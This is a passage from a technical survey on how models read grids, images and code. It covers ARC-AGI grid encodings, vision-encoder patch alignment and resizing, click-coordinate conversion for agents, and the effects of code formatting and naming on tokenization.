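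Extra views of a grid may not help a model trained mostly on one. In *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge*, Talley, Adekunle and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-million-parameter model mostly on row-by-row text. It solved 21.7% of the 120 public evaluation puzzles by itself, but none when they combined row-by-row and column-by-column views. They blame the one-sided training, which would fit the drop in performance of GRAB, the table system in the previous section, after a change of format. But they also say their strict decoding rules may have rejected valid answers over small formatting errors, so the zero may exaggerate the problem. The model also often wrote too many cells when a grid was larger than 20×20.

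A third remedy is to give each token a row number and a column number instead of a single position in the sequence. The cell directly below another then has the same column number and a row number one higher, however wide the grid is. Costa and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on ten ARC puzzles, with a separate model for each puzzle. Models with this two-dimensional encoding clearly beat models with the ordinary one-dimensional encoding, even when the one-dimensional models also had brackets around each row. With 10,000 training examples, the two-dimensional encoding was the best they tested. With 100,000, the rotary encoding that many language models use was slightly better, so enough data seems to make up for the missing row and column numbers.

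But these models each learned one known rule from thousands of examples, while an ARC solver has to infer a new rule from a handful. In a more realistic test, Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* used a form of rotary encoding with three coordinates. Its small transformer, trained from scratch, solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Those scores measure the whole system, so they do not show how much the encoding helped.

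### Nine descriptions of two game screens

In ARC-AGI-3, software can also describe the grid instead of listing its cells. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) compared nine ways of presenting the opening screens of two games, one played with arrow keys and the other with clicks. Before the test, Banwait wrote an answer key with seven items per screen, including the object the player controls, the goal, the gauges and a winning plan. A clear and correct description of an item earned two points, a partial description earned one, a missing one earned none, and a misleading one lost a point. The maximum score across the two screens was 28.

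| Presentation | Main content | Score | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy Encoder | every cell, with lists of colours and objects | 3 | 3,500 |
| Exploded Inventory | enlarged drawings of the distinct objects | 3 | 180 |
| Surprise Map | unusual patterns highlighted | 4 | 270 |
| Look-alike Threads | shapes that match after turning or scaling | 6 | 140 |
| Blueprint | a redrawn map of floor and walls | 8 | 100 |
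| Foresight Strip | a predicted result for each action | 12 | 140 |
| Visual Routines | paths, connections and objects that fit together | 15 | 240 |
| Role Ledger | guesses about what each object is for | 20 | 380 |
| Fused Briefing | map, computed relations and guesses | 25 | 370 |

Shortening the text did not raise the score by itself. The inventory used about a twentieth of the cell listing's tokens, and both scored 3. The high-scoring presentations included information that software had already worked out. For example, the Fused Briefing for the arrow-key game states that an object is six steps away, a distance the software finds by searching through the floor tiles. It also states that one shape, after a quarter turn and at half the size, is identical to another. It includes a guess, with 80% confidence, that a blue and orange square is the player, and a suggestion to press an arrow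 key to check.

The Fused Briefing therefore changes more than how the grid is serialized. It solves part of the puzzle for the model and adds a map image, which the Legacy Encoder lacked and the 370-token count excludes.

The test also may not have measured a model's understanding. Banwait names no model that read the nine presentations, and says the cell listing scored low partly because it left out things such as the player and the goal. The scores may mostly reflect how much of the answer key each presentation stated outright. Banwait also knew which presentation was which when grading the results.

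The guesses were much less accurate on new games. In 23 games that Banwait had not used to develop the software, it recognized the player in 6 of 14 keyboard games and the gauge of remaining moves in 10 of 20. It correctly predicted everything each key would do in only 1 of 16 games. The software converted all 23 screenshots into grids without error. Banwait's agent therefore presents computed relations as facts and roles as guesses that the model should test.

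### Perception or planning?

Banwait's paper, subtitled "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3", bases that claim partly on a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of the arrow-key game. When given the grid as raw numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. It needed 12 to 24 actions when given a picture, and 6 when it also had a description of the scene and could run code. The difference is large, but Banwait ran each version only once.

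In a second test, the model received screenshots of a harder level and wasted all its actions on irrelevant objects. After Banwait added a description of the objects and how they worked, the model finished the level in 6 actions. This suggests that it could plan once it knew the rules. However, working out the rules is a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test, and it is different from seeing where things are. Banwait's term "perceptual misinduction", a wrong belief about what an object is or does, covers both. The evidence supports the view that planning was not the main obstacle on these levels, but it does not show that reading the grid was.

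Results from Banwait's full agent, which used the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, suggest a smaller effect. Without the briefing and map, the agent cleared 143 of 183 levels in the 25 public games and scored 59.4%. With them, it cleared 138 levels and scored 63.5%. The second run was shorter and had other changes, and Banwait says the difference is not a measured effect of perception. On the competition's hidden games, the agent with the briefing scored 16.53 and the winner of the first milestone prize scored 1.21, but that winner used a different language model.

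That winner, Tufa Labs, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about prepared descriptions. Its model could choose between an image, a text grid and a tool for zooming in on regions. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team credited its gains to image input and better base models, and found that hand-crafted tools made the model worse.

The ARC Prize Foundation argues that neither perception nor input format limits frontier models in ARC-AGI-3. In one version of a public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with specially built software around it, called a harness. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that models can solve such games through the existing format if they have the right strategy. But the harness, from a group at Duke, had the model write and run code, which may also have made the grid easier to read. The result shows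 that a model can get around the format, but not how much trouble the format causes without such help.

Memory has made a large difference for newer models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled with settings that kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that, at the same reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when the harness preserved its reasoning between requests. Trouble reading grids can hardly explain the lower score, since preserving the model's reasoning nearly eliminated the gap. Astra also developed its own shorthand for the state of a game, in effect rewriting the grid for itself.

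### Letting code handle the grid

By December 2026, systems had solved most of both benchmarks. In the December 4 competition results, reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the best entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. GPT-6.2 Astra, tested outside the competition, reached 100% with a harness adapted to it.

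*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs that transform the grids, then pass the results to another agent for revision. Frieder attributes the scores to many design and training choices, not to any single one.

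Programs remove the problem of vertical distance, as database queries do for tables. In code, the cell below `grid[r][c]` is always `grid[r+1][c]`, whether the grid has five columns or 64. The model still has to recognize the pattern and choose the right operation, but it no longer has to count 65 tokens to find the next cell down in a 64-column grid.

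## Images cut into patches

A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, receives a picture as a sequence of tokens. A picture of a grid may therefore not avoid the distance problem of grids written as text, even though it shows each cell directly above the next. How much software shrinks the picture, and where it cuts it into patches, can change what the model counts, reads or clicks.

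### From pixels to tokens

The software first fits the image to the model's limits. Some models resize every image to one fixed size. Qwen-VL models keep the image close to its original size and let the number of tokens vary. InternVL models use tiling, which cuts a large image into squares of a fixed size and usually adds a small version of the whole image.

*ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) describes the remaining steps in the open model Qwen3.8:

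1. The model cuts the image into patches of 16×16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector.
2. A vision encoder, which is itself a transformer, updates each vector with material from the other patches.
3. A small network merges each block of 2×2 patches into one token and projects it into the form that the language model uses.

Each token covers 32×32 pixels. It also has a row number and a column number, as in the two-dimensional encoding that Costa and colleagues tested on ARC puzzles.

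Fine detail can be lost before an image reaches the language model. In one test, the model received two patterns of fine stripes that were identical except that light and dark were swapped. After the first step, the two vectors pointed in clearly different directions, with a cosine distance of 1.42 on a scale from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). In the final tokens the distance was 0.07, so the language model received almost the same input for both.

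*ResVision* also reports that a simple linear decoder could reconstruct patterns from the tokens reasonably well only when the patterns repeated every 42 pixels or more. These models can still read ordinary letters, whose strokes are much closer together, so the encoder probably preserves which letter it is while losing the exact pixels.

### When cells and tokens drift apart

According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, one token covers 28×28 pixels in Claude models. Suppose a picture shows a grid whose cells are 30 pixels wide, starting at the left edge. The first cell ends 2 pixels after the first token, the second cell ends 4 pixels after the second token, and so on:

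| Token | Pixels | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–28 | 28 pixels of cell 1 |
| 2 | 28–56 | 2 pixels of cell 1, 26 of cell 2 |
| 3 | 56–84 | 4 pixels of cell 2, 24 of cell 3 |
| 8 | 196–224 | 14 pixels of cell 7, 14 of cell 8 |
| 14 | 364–392 | 26 pixels of cell 13, 2 of cell 14 |
| 15 | 392–420 | 28 pixels of cell 14 |

The boundaries line up again at pixel 420, after 14 cells and 15 tokens. They drift the same way vertically, so the token in row 8 and column 8 covers one corner of each of four cells.

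One might expect cells of exactly 28 pixels to be easier, but for counting they are harder. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, showed models a 6×6 grid of randomly coloured squares, asked for the size of the grid, and varied only the width of the cells. Claude 3.7's accuracy dropped at 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84 pixels, all multiples of 14. Claude 4.5 had drops at the same widths. For Qwen3-VL 30B, which has 16-pixel patches, the drops came at 48, 64 and 80 pixels. At these widths every edge falls between two patches, so each patch is a single colour and contains no sign of an edge. (Drops 14 pixels apart would fit Anthropic's 28-pixel tokens if each token merges 2×2 patches.)

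Alignment had the opposite effect when the task was to recover each cell's colour. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew coloured grids with different numbers of cells in 512×512-pixel images. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the colours from the vision encoders of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Accuracy generally fell as the grids got denser, but it peaked locally at 32×32 cells, where each cell fills exactly one 16-pixel patch. It dipped at 64×64, where four cells share each patch and every cell touches a patch boundary.

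The two findings are compatible, because counting depends on edges and copying depends on colours. They mean that no cell size is best for both tasks.

### Small text on a large screen

Anthropic publishes two sets of size limits. Standard models accept up to 1,568 pixels per side and 1,568 tokens per image, and high-resolution models accept up to 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens. The software shrinks anything larger. For a full-screen screenshot with letters 10 pixels tall, the published formula gives:

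| Screenshot | Standard model | Letter height | High-resolution model | Letter height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920×1080 | 1456×819 | 7.6 pixels | unchanged | 10 pixels |
| 3840×2160 | 1456×819 | 3.8 pixels | 2576×1449 | 6.7 pixels |

In the worst of these cases, each token covers a 74-pixel-wide square of the original screen, enough for about three lines of small text. Letters under 4 pixels tall are also hard for a person to read. No prompt can restore the lost pixels, but cropping the screenshot before sending it can preserve them in the part that remains.

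The token limit often matters more than the limit on side length. An A4 page scanned at 1075×1520 pixels is within the 1,568-pixel side limit, but it would need 2,145 tokens, so a standard model receives it at 924×1307.

OpenAI's limits can have an even larger effect. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6000×6000 image needs 35,344 patches on GPT-5.6 at the "original" detail setting. This exceeds the limit of 30,000 per image, so the request fails. At the "high" setting, the software shrinks the image to 2,500 patches, and a letter 10 pixels tall is then less than 3 pixels tall. Despite the setting's name, OpenAI advises against it for tasks that need the original resolution or precise coordinates.

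### Changing the size but not the content

Enlarging an image spreads each detail over more tokens, although it adds no information. One photo in *ResVision* shows a shoe with four white stripes in an area 63 pixels wide, or about two tokens. The model counted three stripes. When the whole photo was four times as large, the same area covered eight tokens and the model counted four.

The average gain is much smaller. A method in *ResVision* sets each image's size according to how much fine detail it contains. The method raised the scores of four recent models, including Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, by 0.7 to 2.7 points across 29 benchmarks with 11,221 questions. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) changed only the number of image tokens in 8-billion-parameter InternVL and Qwen-VL models, and found that more tokens improved accuracy on several benchmarks.

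Enlarging an image can also make a model's answers worse. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) tested ten models, the newest from the Qwen3-VL family, on 1,000 questions about images that they either enlarged by 1.5 to 6 times or placed on a larger white canvas. On average across the enlarged versions, Qwen3-VL-8B kept only 68% of the answers it had originally got right, while the older Pixtral-12B kept 89%. With white space on all sides, Qwen3-VL-8B kept more than Pixtral-12B, 87% compared with 71%.

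Schild and de Melo conclude from the white canvas tests that long, narrow images disrupt the position encoding, and that this does more damage than the extra tokens, which could draw attention away from the content. Pixtral-12B kept only 52% of its right answers when images were padded in one direction, which makes them long and narrow. It kept 71% when they were padded in both directions, even though this adds more tokens.

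Changes in size or padding also corrected 29% to 49% of the originally wrong answers, depending on the model and the type of change. Schild and de Melo see this as a sign that many errors come from the way the image is cut, not from a lack of ability. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because some of the questions have only a few possible answers, and a model that guesses again after each change will sometimes guess correctly. The test shows that the answers are unstable, but it doesn't measure how many questions the models can solve.

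### Details that survive the encoder

In 2024, *Vision language models are blind* drew attention to failures on very simple images. Its tasks included counting line crossings, finding a circled letter, and counting the rows and columns of a grid. GPT-4o averaged 50%, compared with 24% for guessing. Newer models have improved on some similar tasks, and GPT-5.5 can find the shortest path through most pictured mazes. But Claude 4.5 still miscounted grid cells at certain cell widths, and every model that Zhang and colleagues tested had difficulty copying a grid.

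Zhang and colleagues gave models grids in three colours and asked them to write out each grid as numbers, using an assigned number for each colour. GPT-5-mini copied 97% of 6×6 grids perfectly but none of the 9×9 grids, where it got 66% of the cells right. Gemini-3-Flash copied 97% of 9×9 grids and 70% of 12×12 grids perfectly. It copied no 20×20 grid perfectly, though it got 88% of the cells right. Perfect copying is a harsh measure for large grids, because a model that gets each cell right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would copy only about 2% of 20×20 grids perfectly.

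The probes showed that much of this information was still present in the vision encoder's output. On 12×12 grids, Qwen3-VL-8B got 35% of cells right, about the same as guessing among three colours. A probe trained on its encoder's output got every cell right even on 32×32 grids. The probe had an advantage over the language model because it was trained for this task, but it could not have recovered colours that the encoder had lost. Since the probe read the vectors before the merging step, the information could have been lost in that step or in the language model.

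*ResVision* tested counting by placing between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide, measured after merging. With fewer shapes than tokens, the model counted correctly at least 93% of the time. With ten shapes, accuracy fell to 27%, and with more than ten it was zero. A linear classifier recovered the right count from the same tokens every time. As the model counted, its attention moved along the strip by roughly one token per number, a method that fails when two shapes share a token.

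That points to the language model, but the classifier only had to choose among seven possible counts and may have done so by judging how crowded the strip was, which is easier than counting.

### The same puzzle as text and as a picture

Giving a model the same problem in both forms is another way to find where it fails. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles similar to ARC's but simpler. The models had one attempt per puzzle and a medium reasoning budget.

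| Model | Text | Picture | Picture, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |

People who saw the puzzles as pictures solved 73% of them. The models often got the size of the grid in the picture wrong. Python probably helped o3 because it let o3 measure the image with computer-vision software.

The models also had to state the rule behind each puzzle. They sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid, so a wrong grid did not always mean a failure to reason. With pictures and Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the intended rule for 23.5% of puzzles but drew the correct grid for only 5.8%. For o3 the figures were 40.0% and 29.2%. Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as a wrong grid size or a misplaced object, in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

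However, the text contained information that the picture lacked. It represented each colour as a number, and numbers have an order that colours do not. In one puzzle, o3 based its rule on the colour with the largest number. About 27% of o3's correct answers on text, with Python available, came from rules that were wrong or that the puzzle's designers had not intended. The models also had to answer in numbers in both conditions, so with pictures they had to translate colours into numbers. Both differences favour text, though they are unlikely to explain a gap of 55 to 72 points.

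Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, tested newer models on 100 mazes, presented as pictures and as text. At low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 2 mazes from pictures and 80 from text, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 and 90. These models could find a path but had trouble reading the maze from a picture. In three examples, the earlier Opus 4.6 read a 5×5 maze as 7×7, an 8×8 maze as 10×10 and a 9×9 maze as 11×11, perhaps because it counted a frame around the maze.

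GPT-5.5 had a different problem. Without reasoning, it solved all eight of the nearly empty mazes from pictures, so it could read a simple grid, but it solved only 15 of the 100 mazes overall. With medium reasoning effort, it solved 96. It solved four of ten harder mazes of 20×20 cells and ran out of tokens on two of the others. Where their reasoning was visible, the models first wrote the maze out as a text grid and then searched it step by step, even when told not to.

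Models sometimes do better with images than with text. In the table tests described earlier, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was about ten percentage points higher with images. *The Gordian Knot for VLMs* (2026) asked models whether two knot diagrams had the same code, a list of numbers that describes the crossings. Claude answered correctly about 90% of the time when given the diagrams, but did no better than chance when given the codes themselves. Comparing two drawings may be easier than comparing two lists of numbers.

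For ARC puzzles, *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) recommends using pictures to find the rule and text to apply it cell by cell. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that slightly distorted pictures worked better than pixel-perfect ones in early experiments. It suggests that perfect pictures encourage models to go through the grid cell by cell instead of looking for shapes. Distortion would also move cell edges off the patch boundaries, which might help for the reason Hu and colleagues found.

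### Reading correctly but reasoning worse

A model can read a picture correctly and still reason less well from it. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, turned 500 maths problems into images of black text on a white background. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 75.5% of the problems as text and 70.9% as images. When the model transcribed the image and then worked from its own transcription, it solved 76.4%. The scores of three smaller or older models fell by 6 to 11 points with images and recovered almost completely with transcriptions.

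Lau and colleagues also point out that Qwen3-VL-8B could correctly transcribe 92% of the problems it got wrong when shown them as images, but this means little by itself because it transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly. The model's recovery when given its own transcriptions is much better evidence, since they contained only what it had read from the images.

Newer models have the gap too. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma4-31B fell from 76.1% with text to 66.0% with images, Qwen3.6-27B from 73.9% to 65.6%, and Gemini-3.6-Flash from 82.0% to 77.8%. This comparison did not include transcriptions, so misreading may account for part of the drop. When an image consists mostly of text, asking the model to transcribe it first is a simple precaution.

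### Clicking on a resized screen

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and returning the coordinates of the next click. If software shrinks the screenshot before the model sees it, the model's coordinates refer to the smaller image. Suppose a button is at (1600, 900) on a 1920×1080 screen. A standard Claude model receives the screenshot at 1456×819, where the button is at about (1213, 683). If the agent's software clicks there without converting the coordinates, the click lands 387 pixels to the left of the button and 217 pixels above it.

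The conversion is simple:

x on screen = x from model × (screen width / resized width)

The same formula gives y when heights replace widths. Skipping this conversion causes an error that grows with distance from the top-left corner, so clicks near that corner may still work while those at the bottom right fail. Someone who looks only at the failed clicks could wrongly blame the model's image perception.

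Clicks also miss when they are converted using the wrong resized width. A developer who knows only the limit of 1,568 pixels per side might assume the screenshot shrinks to 1568×882, which would put the converted click about 114 pixels too far left. Switching models can cause the same error, because a high-resolution Claude model receives this screenshot at full size and a standard one does not.

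Anthropic recommends resizing images before sending them, so that the coordinates the model returns match an image the developer has. In Anthropic's computer and browser use tools, oversized screenshots cause an error. The system shrinks other oversized images without warning unless the developer asks for an error.

Agents can also zoom in on part of the screen to read small text, but then they have to relate the enlarged part to the whole. If a crop starts at x₀ and is enlarged z times, a point at x in the crop is at x₀ + x/z in the original screenshot. The model also has to work out where the crop belongs, because it encodes the crop as a new image with its own row and column numbers. In *ResVision*, models given only an enlarged crop matched it to the right place in the original image 40% to 48% of the time. Accuracy was 72% when the original was better sized and each crop appeared next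 to a second copy of the original with the crop's location marked.

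## Code with different spacing and names

A compiler ignores many formatting and naming choices. It treats `total=price*count` and `total = price * count` as the same program, and renaming a list from `sortedList` to `sorted_list` makes no difference as long as the name changes everywhere. A language model, however, receives different tokens for each version, as it did for the dot grids with and without spaces.

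### How spaces and names change the tokens

A compiler splits `x+1` into a name, an operator and a number, with or without spaces. A model's tokenizer splits text by statistics instead, as in the earlier split of `.factorial`. Many lines in Python end in `):`, so Qwen3's vocabulary has a single token for those two characters, although the grammar treats them as separate symbols. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked seven tokenizers on code in six programming languages. In six of the tokenizers, 50% to 68% of punctuation marks ended in the middle of a token.

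Spaces matter because most tokenizers split text before each space and don't merge across the split. A word keeps the space in front of it, so vocabularies contain the same word with and without a leading space as two different tokens, as *Say Anything but This* (2026) points out. A word that directly follows a bracket or an operator has no leading space and may merge with the punctuation instead. In these examples from Li and colleagues, ␣ marks a space inside a token:

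| Change | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| Space before each name | `:i` `+len` `(sub` `string` | `:` `␣i` `+` `␣len` `(` `␣substring` |
| camelCase to snake_case | `␣sorted` `L` `st` | `␣sorted` `_lst` |
| Lower case to capitals | `␣triangle` `_area` | `␣TRI` `ANGLE` `_AREA` |

Token boundaries cause errors when a prompt stops in the middle of a token, which can happen with autocomplete. For example, a prompt might end in `def main()` when the next character should be a colon. In the training data, `():` was one token, so a separate token for `()` suggests that something other than a colon comes next. Qwen3-4B left out such a colon when Xu and colleagues asked it to repeat a piece of code and supplied the beginning. Larger models were no better at this kind of task, and often worse.

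### 24 rewrites that keep the program the same

Li and colleagues tested whether such changes affect a model's work on complete programs. They wrote 24 rules, six that change the naming style and 18 that add a space between neighbouring symbols, and applied them one at a time. The models had to fix bugs, translate programs between Java and Python, or summarize programs. To grade a summary, the researchers had the model recreate the program from it and ran tests on the result.

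The experiment used 1,546 inputs and nine models, three sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. The models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer.

The main measure was the flip rate, which is how often the model's answer switched between correct and incorrect when a rule changed the input. It averaged 9.3% for naming rules and 8.3% for spacing rules.

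| Models, from small to large | Flip rate, naming | Flip rate, spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3B, 8B, 70B) | 11.5%, 10.7%, 9.4% | 10.2%, 11.0%, 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B, 7B, 32B) | 7.7%, 8.0%, 8.3% | 7.1%, 8.9%, 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3B, 6.7B, 33B) | 9.9%, 9.0%, 9.0% | 8.4%, 8.7%, 6.3% |

The largest model in each series flipped least often after spacing changes, and these differences were statistically significant. Model size made no significant difference after naming changes.

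Accuracy changed much less than one might expect from the flip rates. No rule changed it by more than 2.9 points on average across the nine models. The biggest single drop came from adding a space after every operator in Java, which lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 43.2% to 34.9%. The same change lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's accuracy by only 0.1 points.

### Removing the formatting

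Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, by contrast, removed every space, line break and indentation that the programming language did not require. This shortened one small Java program from 60 tokens to 47 with GPT-4o's tokenizer. They then gave ten models problem descriptions and programs with the middle section missing, and tested whether the completed programs worked. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and several small open models. Each language had between 314 and 355 problems.

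These are the averages over the ten models:

| Language | Input code tokens saved | Accuracy with formatting | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 34.9% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| C++ | 31.1% | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| C# | 25.3% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Python | 6.5% | 61.2% | 61.6% |

Four of the 40 comparisons between formatted and unformatted code were statistically significant, and all four were gains. GPT-4o's accuracy in Python, for example, rose from 66.4% to 71.5%. The largest drop was 4.2 points, for the small model Phi-3.5 in C++.

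Removing only one kind of formatting was sometimes worse than removing all of it. Gemini 1.5 solved 76.4% of the C# problems with all optional formatting removed, but 71.3% with only the spaces within lines removed. Pan and colleagues suggest that partly formatted code is rarer in training data.

The models still wrote formatted code even when their input was unformatted, so output tokens fell by only 2.5%. When given a detailed instruction to leave out formatting, GPT-4o used 26% to 36% fewer output tokens in Java, C++ and C# without losing accuracy. Gemini 1.5 followed the same instruction too literally and also deleted spaces that the language requires, writing `staticbool` for `static bool`, and its accuracy in C# fell to 4.4%.

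### When spaces and capitals carry meaning

Python saves few tokens because its line breaks and indentation are part of the program. These two versions differ only by four spaces:

```
for x in prices:
    total += x
print(total)
```

```
for x in prices:
    total += x
    print(total)
```

The first prints the total once, at the end, while the second prints a running total after every price. Pan and colleagues therefore kept the line breaks and indentation in Python, so their Python result covers only the spaces within lines.

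Other languages need some of their whitespace too. In Java or C++, `a - -b` subtracts `-b` from `a`, but without the spaces it becomes `a--b`, which the compiler rejects. In C++, each preprocessor instruction, such as `#include`, must also be on its own line. A program that strips formatting has to follow these rules, so it can't safely delete every space.

Naming style can also carry meaning. In Go, a capital first letter makes a name visible to other parts of the program. Capitals have no such effect in Python, but programmers usually write constants as `TRIANGLE_AREA` and variables as `triangle_area`. When Li and colleagues put Python names in capitals, they changed the tokens and also gave a misleading hint about what the names stood for. Average accuracy fell by 0.9 points, while changing the names to camelCase raised it by 0.3.

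### Stable averages and changing answers

The two studies' results are compatible, although they seem to disagree about whether formatting matters. A model's average accuracy can stay level while many of its answers change, if the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

The flip rates and accuracies that Li and colleagues published are enough to work out how many answers changed in each direction. For the six naming rules and the three largest models, the numbers are:

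| Model | Rewritten inputs | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2,238 | 102 | 83 | +19 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 2,247 | 96 | 105 | −9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,238 | 88 | 123 | −35 |

With DeepSeek-Coder-33B, 201 answers flipped, but the number of correct answers fell by only nine, or 0.4% of the rewritten inputs. The change in average accuracy therefore understates how much naming style affects this model's answers.

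Pan and colleagues did not publish flip counts, so individual answers could have changed in similar ways while the averages stayed stable. Gemini 1.5 solved 67.9% of the 355 Java problems both with and without formatting. If 8% of its answers had flipped, 14 in each direction, the score would have been the same. Their significance test would not have detected these flips, because it compares the number of flips in each direction. With 28 flips, the model would need a net loss of 12 answers, or 3.4 percentage points, for the difference to be significant.

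The average is the right measure for a company that wants to spend less on tokens, and removing optional formatting looks like a reasonable way to save for the models tested. A programmer who needs one particular function translated has more reason to care about flips.

However, an answer might flip even if the model read the code correctly. When a model can barely solve a problem, almost any change to the prompt might change whether it succeeds. Li and colleagues did not measure how often answers flip after a harmless change outside the code, such as a reworded instruction, so it is unclear how much of the 8% to 9% is specific to code formatting.

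The tasks also differed. The models in the formatting study could use a description of the problem, while a model translating a program has to infer what the program does from its code.

### Token boundaries or unfamiliar text?

Li and colleagues attribute the flips to tokens that do not match the grammar. Their experiment alone cannot establish this, because adding a space changes the text as well as the tokens.

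Some of their evidence suggests that tokenization contributes to the flips. Answers flipped more often when a rewrite caused the tokenizer to split a name differently. For DeepSeek-Coder-33B under the naming rules, 10.8% of answers flipped when at least one name was split differently, compared with 6.6% when none was. But differently split names cannot explain all the flips, because in the three largest models, 61% to 65% of the flips after spacing changes occurred in programs whose names were split as before.

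They also compared the vectors inside Qwen2.5-Coder-32B before and after each rewrite. The vectors were barely similar at the input, became more similar in the middle layers, and diverged again at the end. The researchers conclude that the problem starts in the early layers. But different tokens start with different vectors, so we would expect low similarity at the input even when a rewrite does no harm.

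The middle layers are more informative. For two rules, the vectors stayed far apart even there. The rule that changes `()` to `( )` was among the most disruptive, but the rule that puts a space between a closing bracket and a dot lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 points. Different internal vectors therefore do not always lead to worse answers.

Unfamiliar text is another possible cause. On GitHub, `()` appears about 144 million times in Java code and `( )` only about 195,000 times. But rarity does not explain everything, because adding a space between a dot and a name was also disruptive, and that pattern is much more common. It appears 16% as often as the unspaced version in Java and 38% as often in Python, though these figures may be too high if the counts include ordinary sentences in comments.

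Adding a space before each name lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points in Java and 1.0 in Python, even though it forces a token boundary where the grammar has one, as in `(` `␣substring`. This is hard to reconcile with the grammar explanation, because the change should help if mismatched boundaries are the main problem. Models may handle code that looks familiar better than code that looks unusual, even when the familiar code's token boundaries match the grammar less well.

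### Tokenizers that follow the grammar

In a more direct test, Meister (2026, *TokEval*) trained 24 models that differed only in their tokenizers. Each had 1.27 billion parameters and was trained on the same mixture of mathematics and code. One measure of each tokenizer was how many names, operators and other grammatical units start and end exactly at token boundaries.

Models with better-aligned tokenizers tended to score higher on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, with a correlation of 0.65. But the correlation fell to 0.26 and was no longer significant when Meister accounted for how many of each tokenizer's tokens contained a line break.

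Two of the tokenizers differed only in whether a token could extend across a line break. They aligned with the grammar almost equally well, but the model whose tokens could cross line breaks solved 1.6% of the MBPP problems, while the other solved 21.6%. That gap is about three times the typical variation between repeated training runs. But on HumanEval the models scored 17.7% and 15.2% respectively, so the gap may reflect something specific to MBPP.

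Meister also found that a model was not significantly more likely to solve an individual problem when its tokenizer split that problem's code at grammatical boundaries. This was true of the newly trained models and of five public ones, including Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. All of these models are small, so the result might not hold for larger ones.

Another approach keeps a model's vocabulary and changes only how the tokenizer uses it. In byte-pair encoding, an early merge can rule out a better split later. The German word Rathaus, for example, is Rat plus haus, but a tokenizer trained mostly on English may join the t and the h first. *LangMAP* (Meister, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how common each token is in a particular language, such as German or Python, and chooses the most probable sequence of tokens.

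LangMAP improved alignment with the grammar of code in all 72 combinations of nine programming languages and the vocabularies of eight model families, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Meister and colleagues have not yet tested whether this helps models write or understand code. In human languages, LangMAP brought no significant improvement in eight of nine grammar tests, even after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, it makes models worse because they learned from the old token sequences.

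### Coding agents in 2026

Newer models can still be sensitive to how code is written. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested agents that fix reported problems in whole software projects. The agents used Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 or Qwen 3.6-27B, each with two harnesses.

The researchers used 14 kinds of rewrite, such as renaming local variables, swapping the two branches of an if-statement and adding code that never runs. They picked three of these kinds at random for each altered version of a project. They ran the agents repeatedly on both the original and the altered projects, which separates the effect of the rewrites from the agents' normal variation between runs.

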